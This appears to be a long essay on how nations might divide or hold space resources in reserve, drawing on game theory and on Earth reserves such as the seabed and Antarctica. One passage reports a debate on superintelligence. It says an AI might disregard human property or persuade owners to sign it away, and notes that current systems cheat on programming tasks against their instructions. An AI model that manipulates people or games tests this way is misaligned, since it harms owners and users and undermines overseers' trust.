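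A participant in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a LessWrong discussion of the argument, thinks copying would get much harder once AI systems did the research, because human spies would have nobody to recruit. On this view, a head start of years, or perhaps months, could let even a small nation outgrow everyone else, provided other countries did not attack it or cut off its trade. That condition would be hard to meet, because they would have strong reasons to do both.

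According to Forethought, a lead on Earth would be temporary because the leader would eventually run out of things to invent and the others would catch up. Space could make the lead permanent. If a country with 90% of world output took 90% of the solar system's resources, it would keep that share after the others had matched its technology. This would be true even without any special advantage in space, and Forethought leaves open whether there is one. There might be, because a rival can put solar collectors closer to the Sun and shade everybody else's. Countries would then race to place theirs closer still, until the heat destroyed the machines.

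From that position, the leader might never have to seize the reserve outright. The agreement could formally stay in force while only the leader was able to reach other stars or stop others from reaching them.

### The case for dividing early

The declining side in the example wants to fight because it knows it is declining. Suppose instead that both sides expect a shift, and each thinks it equally likely to end up with the 80% or the 20%. Each expects 0.5 of the reserve from waiting, more than the 0.4 it would get from a war. Not knowing who will be stronger removes the motive for attacking early and makes a fair split easier to accept, since neither side knows that it could get more by holding out.

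People who gain less from each additional galaxy have a further reason to agree on a division early, because they prefer a guaranteed half to a gamble between a fifth and four-fifths. Forethought argues similarly that a country racing to build advanced AI should much prefer 80% of a very large pie to an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing. It suggests that China might even let the United States go through the fastest phase of AI development alone, in return for a credible promise to share power and benefits afterwards and to respect Chinese sovereignty. Someone with linear preferences would be indifferent between the two options, but a deal would still save whatever both sides would have spent on the contest.

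The best time to divide space may be now, while the strongest countries are still unsure of their future rank, because holding a reserve gives them time to find out.

This argument works only if countries are uncertain enough about who would come out ahead, and they may not be. Only a few countries can launch anything large, and they already know they have that advantage. The countries with the best prospects of mining the Moon stayed out of the Moon Agreement decades before anybody could mine it. If American leaders are confident that their country will lead in both AI and rockets, they will see an equal division as a gift to everyone else.

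People who don't know who will win also tend not to know what there is to win. According to *Carving up the future*, Spain and Portugal made their deal within 15 months of Columbus's return, with no maps and only the accounts of a single voyage. Columbus insisted until he died that he had found Asia. The essay recommends working out which questions people can't put off, and agreeing now on what almost everyone would rule out, such as an immortal sadistic dictator.

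Parties could use the first kind of ignorance without suffering from the second by agreeing early on shares and leaving the galaxies undivided. Each would hold a fixed percentage of whatever the reserve later released, with another percentage set aside for people and minds who don't exist yet. Nobody would need to fight over future rank, and questions about what galaxies are good for, who may live there and which ones should stay wild would remain open. The founders would still be using today's ethics to decide how much latecomers deserve, which is one of the questions a reserve is supposed to postpone. They could reduce this problem by making the latecomers' percentage large.

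### Whether titles would last any longer

A percentage is still a promise, though, and so is a title to a galaxy that nobody has reached. If the stronger side breaks such a promise, the declining side gets no more than it would have got by leaving the reserve alone, as the last row of the payoff table shows.

One rough, weakly held estimate puts the market price of a galaxy today between $250 and $25,000. The upper figure is the value of everything the world owns, about $500 trillion, divided by 20 billion galaxies. The lower figure assumes that if all the galaxies together sold for less than about 1% of the world's assets, whoever was in power a thousand years later would call the auction manifestly unfair and either reverse the sales or shoot down the owners' probes. A low price would therefore partly reflect buyers' doubts that they could keep their galaxies.

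Critics of the estimate doubt that wealth lasts that long in any form. Fortunes need constant attention, and over the centuries they tend to pass to whoever manages them or whoever leads the next revolution. But a probe travelling near the speed of light would be hard to hit, and nobody knows whether lasers could do it.

A lopsided division gives people a lasting reason to reverse it. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* objects to a future in which a permanent underclass is rich by 2026 standards while others buy up galaxies. If that underclass were most of the population and could still vote, it would presumably want to reopen the division. An equal division would have more defenders, and a reserve might have even more if most people expected a fair share of it.

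Some people doubt that any human property title would survive superintelligence. One sceptic, who mocks the idea of exchanging AI shares for galaxies, argues that property depends on the power of whoever enforces it, and that titles are otherwise just entries in government databases. The Spanish took the Aztecs' gold because they had more military power. An AI far stronger than any state would not need to respect human titles either, and if it did respect the letter of them, it could still talk the owners into signing everything away. Even a kind AI would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth it found.

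Others reply to the sceptic that companies now train AI systems to follow written instructions to serve their users and obey the law. They argue that governments and shareholders have an interest in keeping such instructions in place, and that if change comes fast, nobody may have time to design a replacement for property. A chief executive who wanted the AI to obey him personally would have to say so in public or persuade his technical staff to conspire with him, and such staff have been quick to resign and found competitors. The sceptic's supporters answer that current systems already cheat on programming tasks, against their instructions, and that Stalin had little trouble filling offices with loyal people.

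Another reply is that people may respect property more to avoid constant fighting than out of fear of the state, and that several powerful AIs might respect one another's holdings for the same reason. The sceptic accepts this but doubts that humans would be included. Ownership might also become weaker than it is on Earth today. Neighbours who cared about suffering would want to inspect a galaxy for torture, and would concede far more to an owner who allowed inspections. The owner of a galaxy might have only limited control over it, much as people who own animals may not torture them. Most participants in this dispute, including some who defend the possibility, think today's shareholdings are unlikely to decide who gets what.

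Early division helps against a future tyrant or a breakdown of human agreements only if the new owners' machines have reached their destination and can defend it by the time the threat arises.

How long that takes depends on distance, because a later craft can overtake an earlier, slower one. By Sandberg's formula, a craft that leaves d years late and travels at speed v₂ still arrives first at distance L if

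L/v₁ − L/v₂ > d

where v₁ is the speed of the early craft. The table assumes a pursuer at 99.99% of light speed, which takes about 11 times as much launch energy per kilogram as 99%. It leaves out the expansion of space and the time needed to slow down.

| Destination | Head start the pursuer can make up if the early craft goes at 50% of light speed | The same if it goes at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Star 10 light-years away | 10 years | 5 weeks |
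| Star 50,000 light-years away | 50,000 years | 500 years |
| Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away | 2.5 million years | 25,000 years |
| Galaxy 1 billion light-years away | 1 billion years | 10 million years |

If the universe were divided early, an owner could be secure around a nearby star within a lifetime. But if an owner sent a probe to Andromeda at 99% of light speed, a later government could overtake it with a faster craft launched up to 25,000 years afterwards. This also helps protect a reserve, since a thief who set out early for a distant galaxy could lose it to a faster pursuer.

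In *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), an emailed reply to the computer scientist Wei Dai, Hanson was much less hopeful about pursuit. He argued that the resources needed to catch settlers who get ahead rise roughly exponentially with their lead. The two results differ because Hanson's settlers already move at the fastest pace they can sustain, while the pursuer in the table has speed to spare. So pursuit can deter a group with poor rockets or little energy, but it can do little to stop one that leaves with the best available technology.

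### Watching for launches

Inspectors can help most by making early launches impossible to hide. Sandberg finds that when two groups race and can see each other's plans, the richer one wins every target by sending probes of the same mass to the same places and spending its extra resources on speed. The poorer group can concentrate on a few targets, but if the richer one knows which they are, it can shift its own effort there. Secrecy therefore helps the weaker side most, and that side does best by launching early and quietly.

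Good monitoring would remove that option. It would do much less to restrain the strongest party, which would also learn from the inspectors' reports that nobody could beat it. Relying on monitoring alone means assuming that some group of countries can together outmatch whoever breaks the rule, and will act when inspectors report a violation.

Inspectors would also have to monitor industry rather than wait for launch sites to appear. A company could disguise the early stages of a vast solar power project as asteroid mining for years. Its collectors might be only millimetres thick and almost invisible edge-on, and it could work on the far side of the Sun from Earth. One researcher who has modelled such projects puts the chance that somebody could hide one at about 20%, and doubts that it could stay hidden for long. But even a short period of secrecy may be enough, because in the same model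 a rival who noticed after four years would have to invest about 80 times the original sum to catch up, and after five years about 150 times. Matching a project that began with $500 million would take $40 billion by the fourth year.

### Stakes and penalties

Countries will be more likely to leave the reserve alone if each is guaranteed a share of it. Suppose a country is guaranteed a share s. If it tries to seize the whole reserve, it succeeds with probability q and otherwise loses its share. If twice as much is twice as good to the country, it keeps the agreement only if s is greater than q. If additional galaxies are worth less and less to it, a smaller share is enough. For example, if value rises with the square root of the amount, the share only has to exceed q².

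| Chance that a seizure would succeed | Stake that deters it, if twice as much is twice as good | Stake that deters it, if extra galaxies add less and less |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 40% | 40% | 16% |
| 60% | 60% | 36% |
| 80% | 80% | 64% |

This has the uncomfortable implication that more powerful countries have to get larger stakes. Equal shares for 190 countries would give each about half a percent, and any country with more than a half-percent chance of taking everything would be tempted to try.

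If two rivals had 60% and 40% chances of seizing the reserve and their preferences were linear, they would have to receive all of it between them before both were content to wait. That would leave nothing for anyone else, including people not yet born. With the less greedy preferences, they would need 52% between them, leaving almost half for others.

Stakes can't work if the rivals are too confident of winning. If both had linear preferences and believed they had a 60% chance, each would need a 60% stake to be deterred from fighting, and the two stakes would add up to 120% of the reserve. Fearon gave this as another cause of war, because each side has private information about its own strength and a reason to exaggerate it. Inspections would also help here by making it harder for either side to fool itself or the other.

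A penalty reduces the stake that a party needs. If a failed attempt also costs it F, measured in shares of the reserve, the stake has to exceed only

q − (1 − q) × F

If an attempt to seize the reserve has a 60% chance of success and failure brings a penalty worth half the reserve, a 40% stake in the reserve is enough to deter a party, instead of 60%. The obvious penalty is to confiscate whatever the culprit owns in the solar system. This should be very effective against people whose wants level off, because they would lose nearly everything they care about. To someone with linear preferences, the whole solar system is worth almost nothing compared with the reserve. The threat would also fail to deter a group that emigrates with everything it values, or a party too strong for anyone to punish.

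Penalties work best when the parties will deal with each other again. Discussing how to slow AI development, Forethought describes the United States and China as players in a repeated game, in which each would soon notice if the other cheated and could respond in kind. Limits on mining or on the number of solar collectors could be enforced the same way, since cheating builds up gradually. A ban on launches is harder to enforce with penalties, because a cheater who sent one large burst of probes might have no later penalty to fear. Rules that slow the build-up of launchers keep the parties in a repeated game for longer than a ban on launches alone.

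Fear of a precedent might also restrain large coalitions. In Forethought's example, 100 people have equal economic power and 51 of them band together to outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on, so anyone invited to join the first coalition should worry about being excluded later. Members of a coalition that wanted to seize a reserve would have the same worry about dividing it. Forethought thinks this fear often fails as a safeguard, because a shared ideology may hold a coalition together, a single government can stop its factions from breaking away, and some people will take the risk.

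AI could give the parties a way to bind themselves, which would solve the commitment problem that Fearon and Powell identified. Forethought suggests that members of a coalition might use AI to make credible commitments never to split. In principle, a rising power could likewise commit to respecting a reserve by handing enforcement to machines that it couldn't later override. But the other side would need to verify that no override existed, which nobody can do today.

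### Ground that somebody already holds

Defence dominance, where territory is easier to defend than to attack, makes people more willing to accept a division because they can expect to keep what they have settled. But it makes an empty reserve more vulnerable, since whoever seized it first would have the same advantage and a single successful seizure would be permanent. It protects a reserve only if defenders that uphold the agreement are already there, such as the probes that would hold systems in trust.

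Sandberg argues that holders who can turn matter into energy could deter invaders by threatening to burn what they hold before it can be taken. An invader would then lose whatever it spent on the attack and gain nothing. This works against invaders who want resources, but it would not stop one who wanted to hurt the holder or keep someone else from getting a galaxy.

A caretaker would also be threatening to destroy the resources it is meant to protect. The threat is credible only if the machine would carry it out, so a false alarm or a faked attack could lead it to destroy one of the reserve's stars. Founders could limit the damage by allowing a caretaker to burn only the asteroid or planet under attack, but a smaller threat would deter fewer invaders.

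A reserve that can send only a few caretakers would do best to put them around the closest stars. Sandberg finds that a good way to win distant territory is to take nearby systems first, at modest speed, and use their resources to launch much faster probes at everything else, so a thief should want the nearest stars most. Pursuers also have the least time to respond there. To catch a thief travelling at 99% of light speed to a star ten light-years away, a pursuer must leave within five weeks.

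## What has happened to reserves on Earth

Because no one can yet take possession of a star, the evidence on how reserves fail has to come from Earth. Governments have often kept land or seabed out of private hands, whether for later users, for one group, or permanently. Sudden seizure is rare in these records. More often, whoever had legal charge of a reserve gave it away in pieces or came to treat it as their own.

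### Seabed sites kept for poorer countries

The deep seabed comes closest to the kind of reserve people propose for space. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea makes the minerals beneath international waters the common heritage of mankind, and the International Seabed Authority has managed them since 1994. Mining companies mostly want nodules, potato-sized lumps that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese and lie four to five kilometres down. The best-known field is the Clarion-Clipperton Zone in the Pacific, between Hawaii and Mexico.

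The diplomats who wrote the convention feared that rich countries would take every good site before poor ones could mine. To prevent this, they required a developed country applying to explore for nodules to propose an area big enough for two mines, split it into halves of equal estimated value and hand over its survey data for both (International Seabed Authority, 2024). The International Seabed Authority decides which half the applicant gets, so the applicant has no reason to make one half worse than the other. The remaining half becomes a "reserved area", open only to developing countries and to the Enterprise, a mining company that the Authority is supposed to run.

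The rule worked well at building a reserve. Contributors put in about 1.39 million square kilometres, more than twice the area of France, and paid for the surveys. But it worked only where applicants had to contribute an area. For two other kinds of deposit, the Authority let them promise the Enterprise a stake in a future joint venture instead. Every applicant for the first kind chose to promise a stake, as did three of the four applicants for the second.

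By 2024 the Authority had given exploration contracts for 502,411 square kilometres of the nodule reserve, or 36%, to contractors from seven developing countries.

| Sponsoring country | Contract | Area (square km) | Who had contributed the sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nauru | 2011 | 74,830 | Germany, Russia, a joint body of six mostly eastern European countries |
| Tonga | 2011 | 74,713 | Germany, Japan, South Korea, France |
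| Kiribati | 2012 | 74,990 | South Korea |
| Singapore | 2015 | 58,280 | A British company |
| Cook Islands | 2016 | 71,937 | A Belgian company |
| China | 2017 | 72,745 | Russia, the joint body, China itself |
| Jamaica | 2021 | 74,916 | The joint body, South Korea, a British company |

On paper, these are the beneficiaries the rule was written for. But Nauru has about 12,000 people and no deep-sea mining industry. A company that wants a contract needs a member country to sponsor it, and the sponsor doesn't have to do the mining. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL, 2025), Nauru's contractor is a wholly owned subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. The same firm owns Tonga's contractor. China contributed sites as an early investor, and a Chinese state company later took some of them back as the contractor of a developing country.

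So early movers got part of a reserve meant for latecomers, without breaking any rule, by finding a latecomer to sponsor them. Founders who set aside a share of the galaxies for poor countries, or for people not yet born, would face the same difficulty, because somebody has to act for the beneficiaries, and those who already have rockets are best able to use a share.

The Authority has been much slower to set up the institutions meant to make the reserve worthwhile. The Enterprise is still in development, and so is the Mining Code, the rules under which anyone could mine. RIFS's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026) predicts that talks on the code will continue into 2027.

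The most serious threat has come from the United States. In 1980 it passed a law allowing its companies to mine the international seabed, as a stopgap until the convention was ready. It never ratified the convention, so the law is still in force. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under that law. ASIL reports that the order's passages on international waters appear to have been added after The Metals Company lobbied for them. The company's new American subsidiary applied for licences within days of the order.

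The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which administers the 1980 law, issued new rules in January 2026 that let a company apply to explore and to mine at the same time. The Metals Company did so the next day, and raised the area it wanted to mine from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres. The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) notes that part of this overlaps with the areas its Nauru and Tonga subsidiaries hold from the Authority. Those areas came out of the reserve. The company is therefore asking the United States for permission to mine some areas that it already holds, for exploration only, on behalf of two developing countries.

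Alberts and Alegría mapped the claims for the news site Mongabay in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, and found that other applicants want sites still in the reserve. Together, the American applications and two older American licences cover about half as much of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone as the Authority has designated for mining. NOAA says that seabed mining is a freedom of the high seas, like fishing, as long as miners show reasonable regard for other countries' interests. The Authority and the European Commission dispute this.

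As of November 2026, nobody has mined the seabed commercially. NOAA has certified one of The Metals Company's exploration applications, so that application can go on to environmental review. Conservation groups sued over the certification in September, arguing that the agency had withheld documents from the public (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). The company expects a decision on its application to mine by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). That decision may only be another certification. A senior NOAA official told an industry conference that the first certification for commercial mining would come within two months and the first permit within twelve (Van Dyke, *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea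 Mining Certification Within Two Months*). In August the company did not plan to start up its collecting equipment until late 2027 (The Metals Company, *TMC Provides Second Quarter 2026 Corporate Update*, 2026).

The Authority's response shows how little a holder can do about a contractor that can apply elsewhere. In July 2025 it opened an inquiry into whether the company's subsidiaries were still complying with their contracts. The subsidiaries took the Authority to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, arguing that the inquiry was unfair. In July 2026 the tribunal ordered the Authority to give them due process while the case continues. The Authority's council was then considering whether to extend the Nauru contract, and many members treated that as separate from the inquiry, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026). The Authority extended the contract the same month,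 according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026). Ending the contract would have left Nauru without its contractor and would not have stopped the company from applying to the US government.

### Antarctica's frozen claims

By the 1950s seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica. The British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped, and in 1952 an Argentine party fired over the heads of British men landing at Hope Bay. The United States and the Soviet Union claimed nothing, recognised no other country's claim and reserved the right to make their own later.

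All of them signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, along with three other countries that had been doing research there. Article IV leaves the claims unsettled: a country gives up nothing by joining, nothing anyone does on the continent while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim, and nobody may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. Britain and Argentina could therefore both sign without conceding anything, and neither gains title by building another base. The rule that nobody gains title to a star by arriving first would work the same way.

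Antarctica has no government. Under the Antarctic Treaty, the countries that do substantial research there, currently 29, make decisions by consensus, and each may send inspectors to any station at any time. The treaty also bans military bases and nuclear tests.

The 1959 Antarctic Treaty did not cover minerals, and the reserve nearly opened to mining as a result. In 1988, after six years of negotiation, the parties adopted a convention that would have allowed mining under strict conditions. Early in 1989 an Argentine supply ship ran aground and leaked fuel off the Antarctic Peninsula, and two months later the Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska. Australia and France then refused to sign the convention. It needed the approval of all the countries with territorial claims, including these two, so it never took effect. In 1991 the parties instead signed the Madrid Protocol, which bans all mineral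 activity except scientific research.

The ban on mining in Antarctica has no end date, although people often say it expires in 2048. Until then, lifting it takes the agreement of every country with a vote. From 2048, 50 years after the protocol took effect, any of those countries can call a conference to review it. Even then, all 26 countries that had a vote in 1991 would have to ratify a change, and binding rules on mining would have to be in force first. The weak point is a withdrawal clause. If a conference adopts a change that hasn't taken effect within three years, any country may give notice and leave two years later. A country that wanted to mine would therefore need a majority at the conference to vote for some amendment, but the amendment wouldn't have to take effect.

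A review date can pass without a crisis. Since 1991, 30 years after the 1959 Antarctic Treaty took effect, any voting member has been able to call a conference to review it, and none has done so.

Antarctica's ice probably explains much of this restraint. It covers about 98% of the continent and averages around two kilometres thick, and oil companies have had cheaper places to drill. The surrounding ocean is easier to exploit, and cooperation there has been more strained. A separate agreement caps the catch of krill, which are small shrimp-like animals. In 2025 fleets reached the cap for the first time, and the fishery closed months early. China and Russia have blocked proposals for new marine reserves there for years, since these decisions also require consensus.

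The treaty had other advantages in 1959. Every country then able to take a large part of the continent was a member, and each of the two strongest preferred an empty Antarctica to one with the other's missiles in it. Neither could be sure of winning a race for the continent, and the earlier model of shifting power predicts restraint in that situation.

### Parks that governments shrank

Governments usually announce national parks as permanent, so parks are a good test of how well such promises last. In *The Uncertain Future of Protected Lands and Waters* (Science, 2019), Rachel Golden Kroner and colleagues collected laws and decrees that weakened a protected area's rules, shrank it or abolished it.

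Researchers found that 73 countries removed or weakened the protection of reserves 3,749 times between 1892 and 2018. These changes removed protection from 519,857 square kilometres, roughly the area of Spain, and weakened it across another 1.66 million, roughly the area of Iran. About 62% were linked to industrial-scale extraction and development, such as mining, oil drilling, dams and large farms. Some of the others settled land claims by local people, and not everyone would count those as losses.

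By 2018 governments had protected around 20 million square kilometres of land. They had removed protection from an area equal to about 2.6% of that and weakened the rules on about 8%. That is a fairly good record, but about 78% of the changes came after 2000, at a rate of about 150 a year. The world had about 240,000 protected areas in 2018, so the yearly chance of a change to any one of them was very roughly one in a thousand. The true figure is probably higher, because the researchers searched thoroughly only in the United States and the Amazonian countries and relied elsewhere on whatever records they could find. Better records and more parks may explain part of the recent rise.

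That happens to match the risk of losing a whole reserve that earlier sections used as an illustration, but most of these changes were milder, taking only part of one park and leaving the others alone.

A typical case is Yosemite, which became a national park in 1890. In 1905 Congress removed about a third of it, largely to benefit loggers and miners. In 1913 it let San Francisco dam the park's Hetch Hetchy valley for drinking water. Each time a small group wanted a specific piece of land, while the public that lost it was large and mostly far away. Both decisions were legal, and the body that holds a park can usually change its boundaries by passing an ordinary law.

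The count stops in 2018, but US protections have continued to change. In 2021 President Biden restored the Bears Ears National Monument in Utah, which President Trump had cut by about 85% in December 2017. In 2025 the Justice Department dropped a view it had held since 1938 and concluded that a president may abolish a monument. That year Trump also opened a large part of a protected area in the central Pacific to commercial fishing.

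Governments have created parks much faster than they have cut them, and in 2022 nearly all governments agreed to protect 30% of the world's land and sea by 2030. A reserve in space couldn't make up for losses by adding new areas, because it would be largest when it was founded.

### One lot in seven

The Clergy Reserves of Upper Canada, now southern Ontario, show how a reserve can fail because of where it is and whom it benefits. In 1791 the British Parliament ordered the colony's government to set aside land for the support of "a Protestant clergy", equal in value to one-seventh of all the land it granted to settlers. Officials kept another seventh for the Crown. They spread both reserves through every township in a chequered pattern, so reserved lots lay between the farms. The Clergy Reserves totalled about 2.4 million acres.

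The pattern was supposed to raise rents on the reserved lots as settlers cleared the land around them, and the rents would pay for the church. In the meantime, few people wanted to rent a lot when they could own one nearby for little or nothing, so forest remained on many of the reserves. Settlers had to build roads past them and lived farther from their neighbours. In a questionnaire sent to every township in 1817, the Scottish reformer Robert Gourlay asked what was holding back its improvement, and many of those who replied blamed the reserves.

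Settlers also objected to who benefited. The law didn't define "a Protestant clergy", and the Church of England claimed all the income, though only a minority of settlers belonged to it. The Church of Scotland demanded a share. Methodists, Baptists and others thought all churches should get a share, or that the money should go to schools. John Strachan, the Anglican clergyman who pressed his church's claim hardest, sat on the council that advised the governor. In 1836 the departing lieutenant governor, John Colborne, used land from the reserves to endow 44 Anglican parishes. The reserves were among the grievances behind the armed rebellion of 1837.

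Parliament in London tried to save Canada's clergy reserves by loosening the rules on them. In 1827 it allowed the sale of up to a quarter of the reserves, at no more than 100,000 acres a year. In 1840 it divided the proceeds among more churches, though the churches of England and Scotland still got the most. Neither step ended the dispute. In 1853 Parliament gave the Canadian legislature control of the reserves, and the legislature abolished them a year later. It compensated clergy who already drew an income from the reserves and gave the rest of the money to local governments.

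The reserves had lasted 63 years. Whether their end was a failure depends on their purpose. The church lost land it had expected to keep forever, but people who arrived after 1791 and had no say in the original decision eventually used the land as most of them wanted. That is close to what a reserve for later decision is meant to allow.

Some historians think private speculators who left their land empty held up settlement at least as much as the reserves did. The reserves were easier to blame, since everybody could see the empty lots and most people belonged to churches that did not benefit from them. From 1785 the United States Congress ran a similar scheme with a more popular beneficiary, reserving one lot in every 36 in its new townships for public schools. Many eastern states soon sold their lots, often badly, but western states still own tens of millions of acres of such land.

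A reserve that begins at the edge of the solar system would have no settled areas inside it. The Canadian problem would appear if founders gave out some nearby star systems and kept the neighbouring ones empty. Settlers would then be surrounded by unused stars, which would become more valuable to them the longer they waited.

### South Africa's sacred trust

Germany lost South West Africa, now Namibia, in the First World War, and in 1920 the League of Nations placed it under South African administration as a "sacred trust of civilisation". South Africa could govern the territory under its own laws, but it had to promote the welfare of the inhabitants, report every year to a commission in Geneva and get the League's consent before changing the terms of the trust.

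The territory bordered South Africa and had diamonds and ranch land, and white South Africans settled there in large numbers. When the League dissolved in 1946, South Africa asked the new United Nations to approve annexation, but the General Assembly refused. Other countries placed similar League territories in Africa and the Pacific under a new UN trusteeship system, but South Africa declined. In 1949 it stopped sending reports and gave the territory's white voters seats in its own parliament. It never formally annexed the territory, because it already had most of what annexation would have brought.

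The International Court of Justice advised in 1950 that the mandate was still binding and that South Africa could not change the territory's status alone. After the court rejected the case brought by Ethiopia and Liberia in 1966, the General Assembly voted to end the mandate, but South Africa stayed. In 1970 the Security Council declared its presence illegal and asked the court about the legal consequences. In June 1971 the judges answered, by 13 votes to 2, that South Africa had to withdraw immediately, and by 11 to 4 that other UN members had to treat its presence as illegal and avoid any dealings that implied it was legal.

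The South African government rejected the opinion and stayed in Namibia for almost 19 more years. It left after a long guerrilla war, growing international pressure and a 1988 agreement that also sent Cuban troops home from Angola. Namibia became independent in March 1990. South Africa claimed the territory's main port, Walvis Bay, on separate grounds and kept it until 1994.

Still, the legal rulings had some effect. South Africa could not get its title recognised, so it never had a settled claim to trade away or leave to a successor. When it finally gave up, the UN already had a plan for elections, approved by the Security Council in 1978. But none of this could remove a trustee that was stronger than its neighbours and willing to put up with condemnation.

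Most trustees behaved better. The UN trusteeship system covered 11 territories, and by 1994 all of them had become independent or joined another country. It is hard to tell how much trusteeship contributed to this, because Britain and France were leaving their ordinary colonies in the same years.

### What the surviving reserves had in common

The table compares the five records on the conditions that people most often credit for Antarctica's success.

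| Reserve | How much anyone wanted it | Who could detect a breach | Who held it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep seabed | Little at first, more since 2010 | The Authority, for its members | 171 countries and the European Union, without the United States | 36% under exploration contracts, and American mining permits pending |
| Antarctica | Little | Any voting member, anywhere | 29 countries by consensus | Intact after 67 years |
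| Protected areas | A lot, in particular places | Courts, press and campaigners | One government each | Mostly intact |
| Clergy Reserves | More each year, as farms spread | Everyone in the township | A colonial government | Abolished after 63 years |
| South West Africa | A lot, by one neighbour | A commission without powers | That neighbour | Held for over 23 years after the UN ended the mandate |

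Antarctica had low value, mutual inspection and no single holder, so we can't tell from its success alone which of these mattered. The other cases help a little.

Reserves seem to last mainly when what they protect has little value. Governments mostly cut parks where somebody wanted to mine, dam or farm, and there was little conflict over the nodule reserve while nobody could make money from nodules. This is discouraging for a reserve in space, since distant stars could become much more valuable to a would-be owner within a few years once somebody can reach them. Antarctica's value has had 67 years to rise slowly, so the treaty's members have had time to adjust.

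Monitoring was not enough without the power to act on it. The United Nations knew what South Africa was doing, and anyone can see which sites American companies have applied for. Inspection probably works better in Antarctica because the inspectors come from countries that could respond in kind if a rival broke the rules, for example by building their own bases.

Sharing control among many countries helped protect reserves, but it was not enough for the seabed. No single country can give away the reserved areas there, yet this did not restrain a powerful country outside the agreement. The Antarctic agreement included every serious contender from the start. In this respect the rules for space look stronger than those for the seabed, because all the leading space powers belong to the Outer Space Treaty, though any of them could leave.

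Some reserves have also survived under a single holder. One government controls each park, and most parks survive. Their main protectors are voters, courts and campaigners inside the country. South West Africa's inhabitants had no vote in the parliament that ruled them, and people who haven't been born would have no vote either.

### What five cases cannot show about space

A different five cases could suggest a different pattern. The Clergy Reserves and South West Africa (now Namibia) are famous because people fought over them, while quiet successes tend to be forgotten. Antarctica appears on such lists because it survived. The five are also different kinds of reserve. Parks are meant to stay empty permanently, the Clergy Reserves had a named beneficiary, and South West Africa belonged to the people who lived there. Only the seabed regime set areas aside mainly so that people who couldn't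 yet use them would get a share later.

Even the best record, Antarctica's, is too short to be good evidence that a reserve would last a long time. The table gives the probability that Antarctica's arrangement would have lasted from 1959 to 2026 if it had a fixed chance of collapse each year.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Chance of surviving 67 years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 94% |
| 1 in 100 | 51% |
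| 3 in 100 | 13% |
| 4.4 in 100 | 5% |

So Antarctica's survival is consistent with an annual risk of collapse of either one in a thousand or one in a hundred. A reserve would probably last a few centuries at the lower risk, but at the higher one it would more likely than not be gone within 70 years. Ruling out a risk above one in a thousand at the usual 5% standard would take about 3,000 years without a collapse, which is longer than almost any human institution has lasted.

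South Africa, the mining companies and the settlers of Upper Canada also had far more to lose elsewhere than they could gain from the reserve, so trade, reputation and the risk of war restrained them. No case on Earth involved stakes as lopsided as one solar system against the rest of the universe. None used machines as guards either, so these cases can't help us judge the proposals for caretaker probes.

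The most worrying difference between reserves on Earth and in space is that people on Earth often recovered what they had lost. Biden restored Bears Ears four years after Trump cut it, and Namibia became independent after 70 years under South Africa. Both recoveries were possible because the land was still within reach and people were there to demand it, as Namibians did by fighting for more than 20 years. An empty star system has no inhabitants to resist a trustee who refuses to leave, and outsiders may never be able to remove one.

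## Releasing the reserve in stages, and how long to hold it

Governments on Earth mostly opened their reserves piece by piece without planning to, as one interest group after another wore down the rules. Two proposals for space would plan the stages from the start. People would give out one portion, or tranche, of the reserve, see how it went, and change the rules before giving out the next.

### A tenth at a time

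The AI Futures Project floats releasing 10% now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium, and so on, in its *Space Governance Plan*, a supplement to *AI 2040* published in July 2026 under the heading "Speculative Analysis". This account relies on a summary by a LessWrong critic of the scenario, who doesn't list the later dates or say which galaxies make up each tenth.

If each release date is ten times as far off as the one before, half the reachable universe will have owners after 100,000 years, and the last tenth will be released after ten billion years. By then, expansion will have carried about 80% of today's reachable galaxies out of reach, so the order in which regions are released matters.

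| Order in which the tenths come out | Share of the reachable universe lost to expansion |
|---|---|
| Nearest first | 20% |
| A mixture of distances each time | 10% |
| Farthest first | None |

(The table assumes that owners leave at light speed on the day their tenth comes out. Caretaker probes sent ahead would save most of the lost galaxies.)

Releasing the farthest parts first is less strange than it sounds, because people could release the solar system on the same day as the most distant tenth of the reserve. The solar system is too small to affect the totals.

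Expansion is the smaller worry, though. With a constant seizure hazard, most of the tenths would never come out at all.

| Yearly chance that someone seizes the reserve | Share released before that happens, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 14% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 23% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 33% |
| 1 in a million | 53% |

Each wait is roughly ten times as long as the last, so making the reserve ten times as safe saves only about one more tenth of it. The schedule makes sense only if people expect the hazard to fall steeply over the centuries.

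### Shells of a thousand light-years

The critic's own version would allocate everything within 1,000 light-years now and let "some future competition or civic process" assign each successive 1,000-light-year shell. The critic doesn't say how often the rounds would happen, and says the idea came from a few minutes' thought.

There are about four stars per thousand cubic light-years near the Sun. Stars become sparser above and below the Milky Way's disc, and after adjusting for this, the first shell holds about ten million stars, or 0.01% of the galaxy's total.

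| Shell | Distance from the Sun (light-years) | Stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1,000 | 10 million |
| 2 | 1,000 to 2,000 | 60 million |
| 3 | 2,000 to 3,000 | 110 million |
| 10 | 9,000 to 10,000 | 500 million |

(These are rough estimates from a simple model of the disc.)

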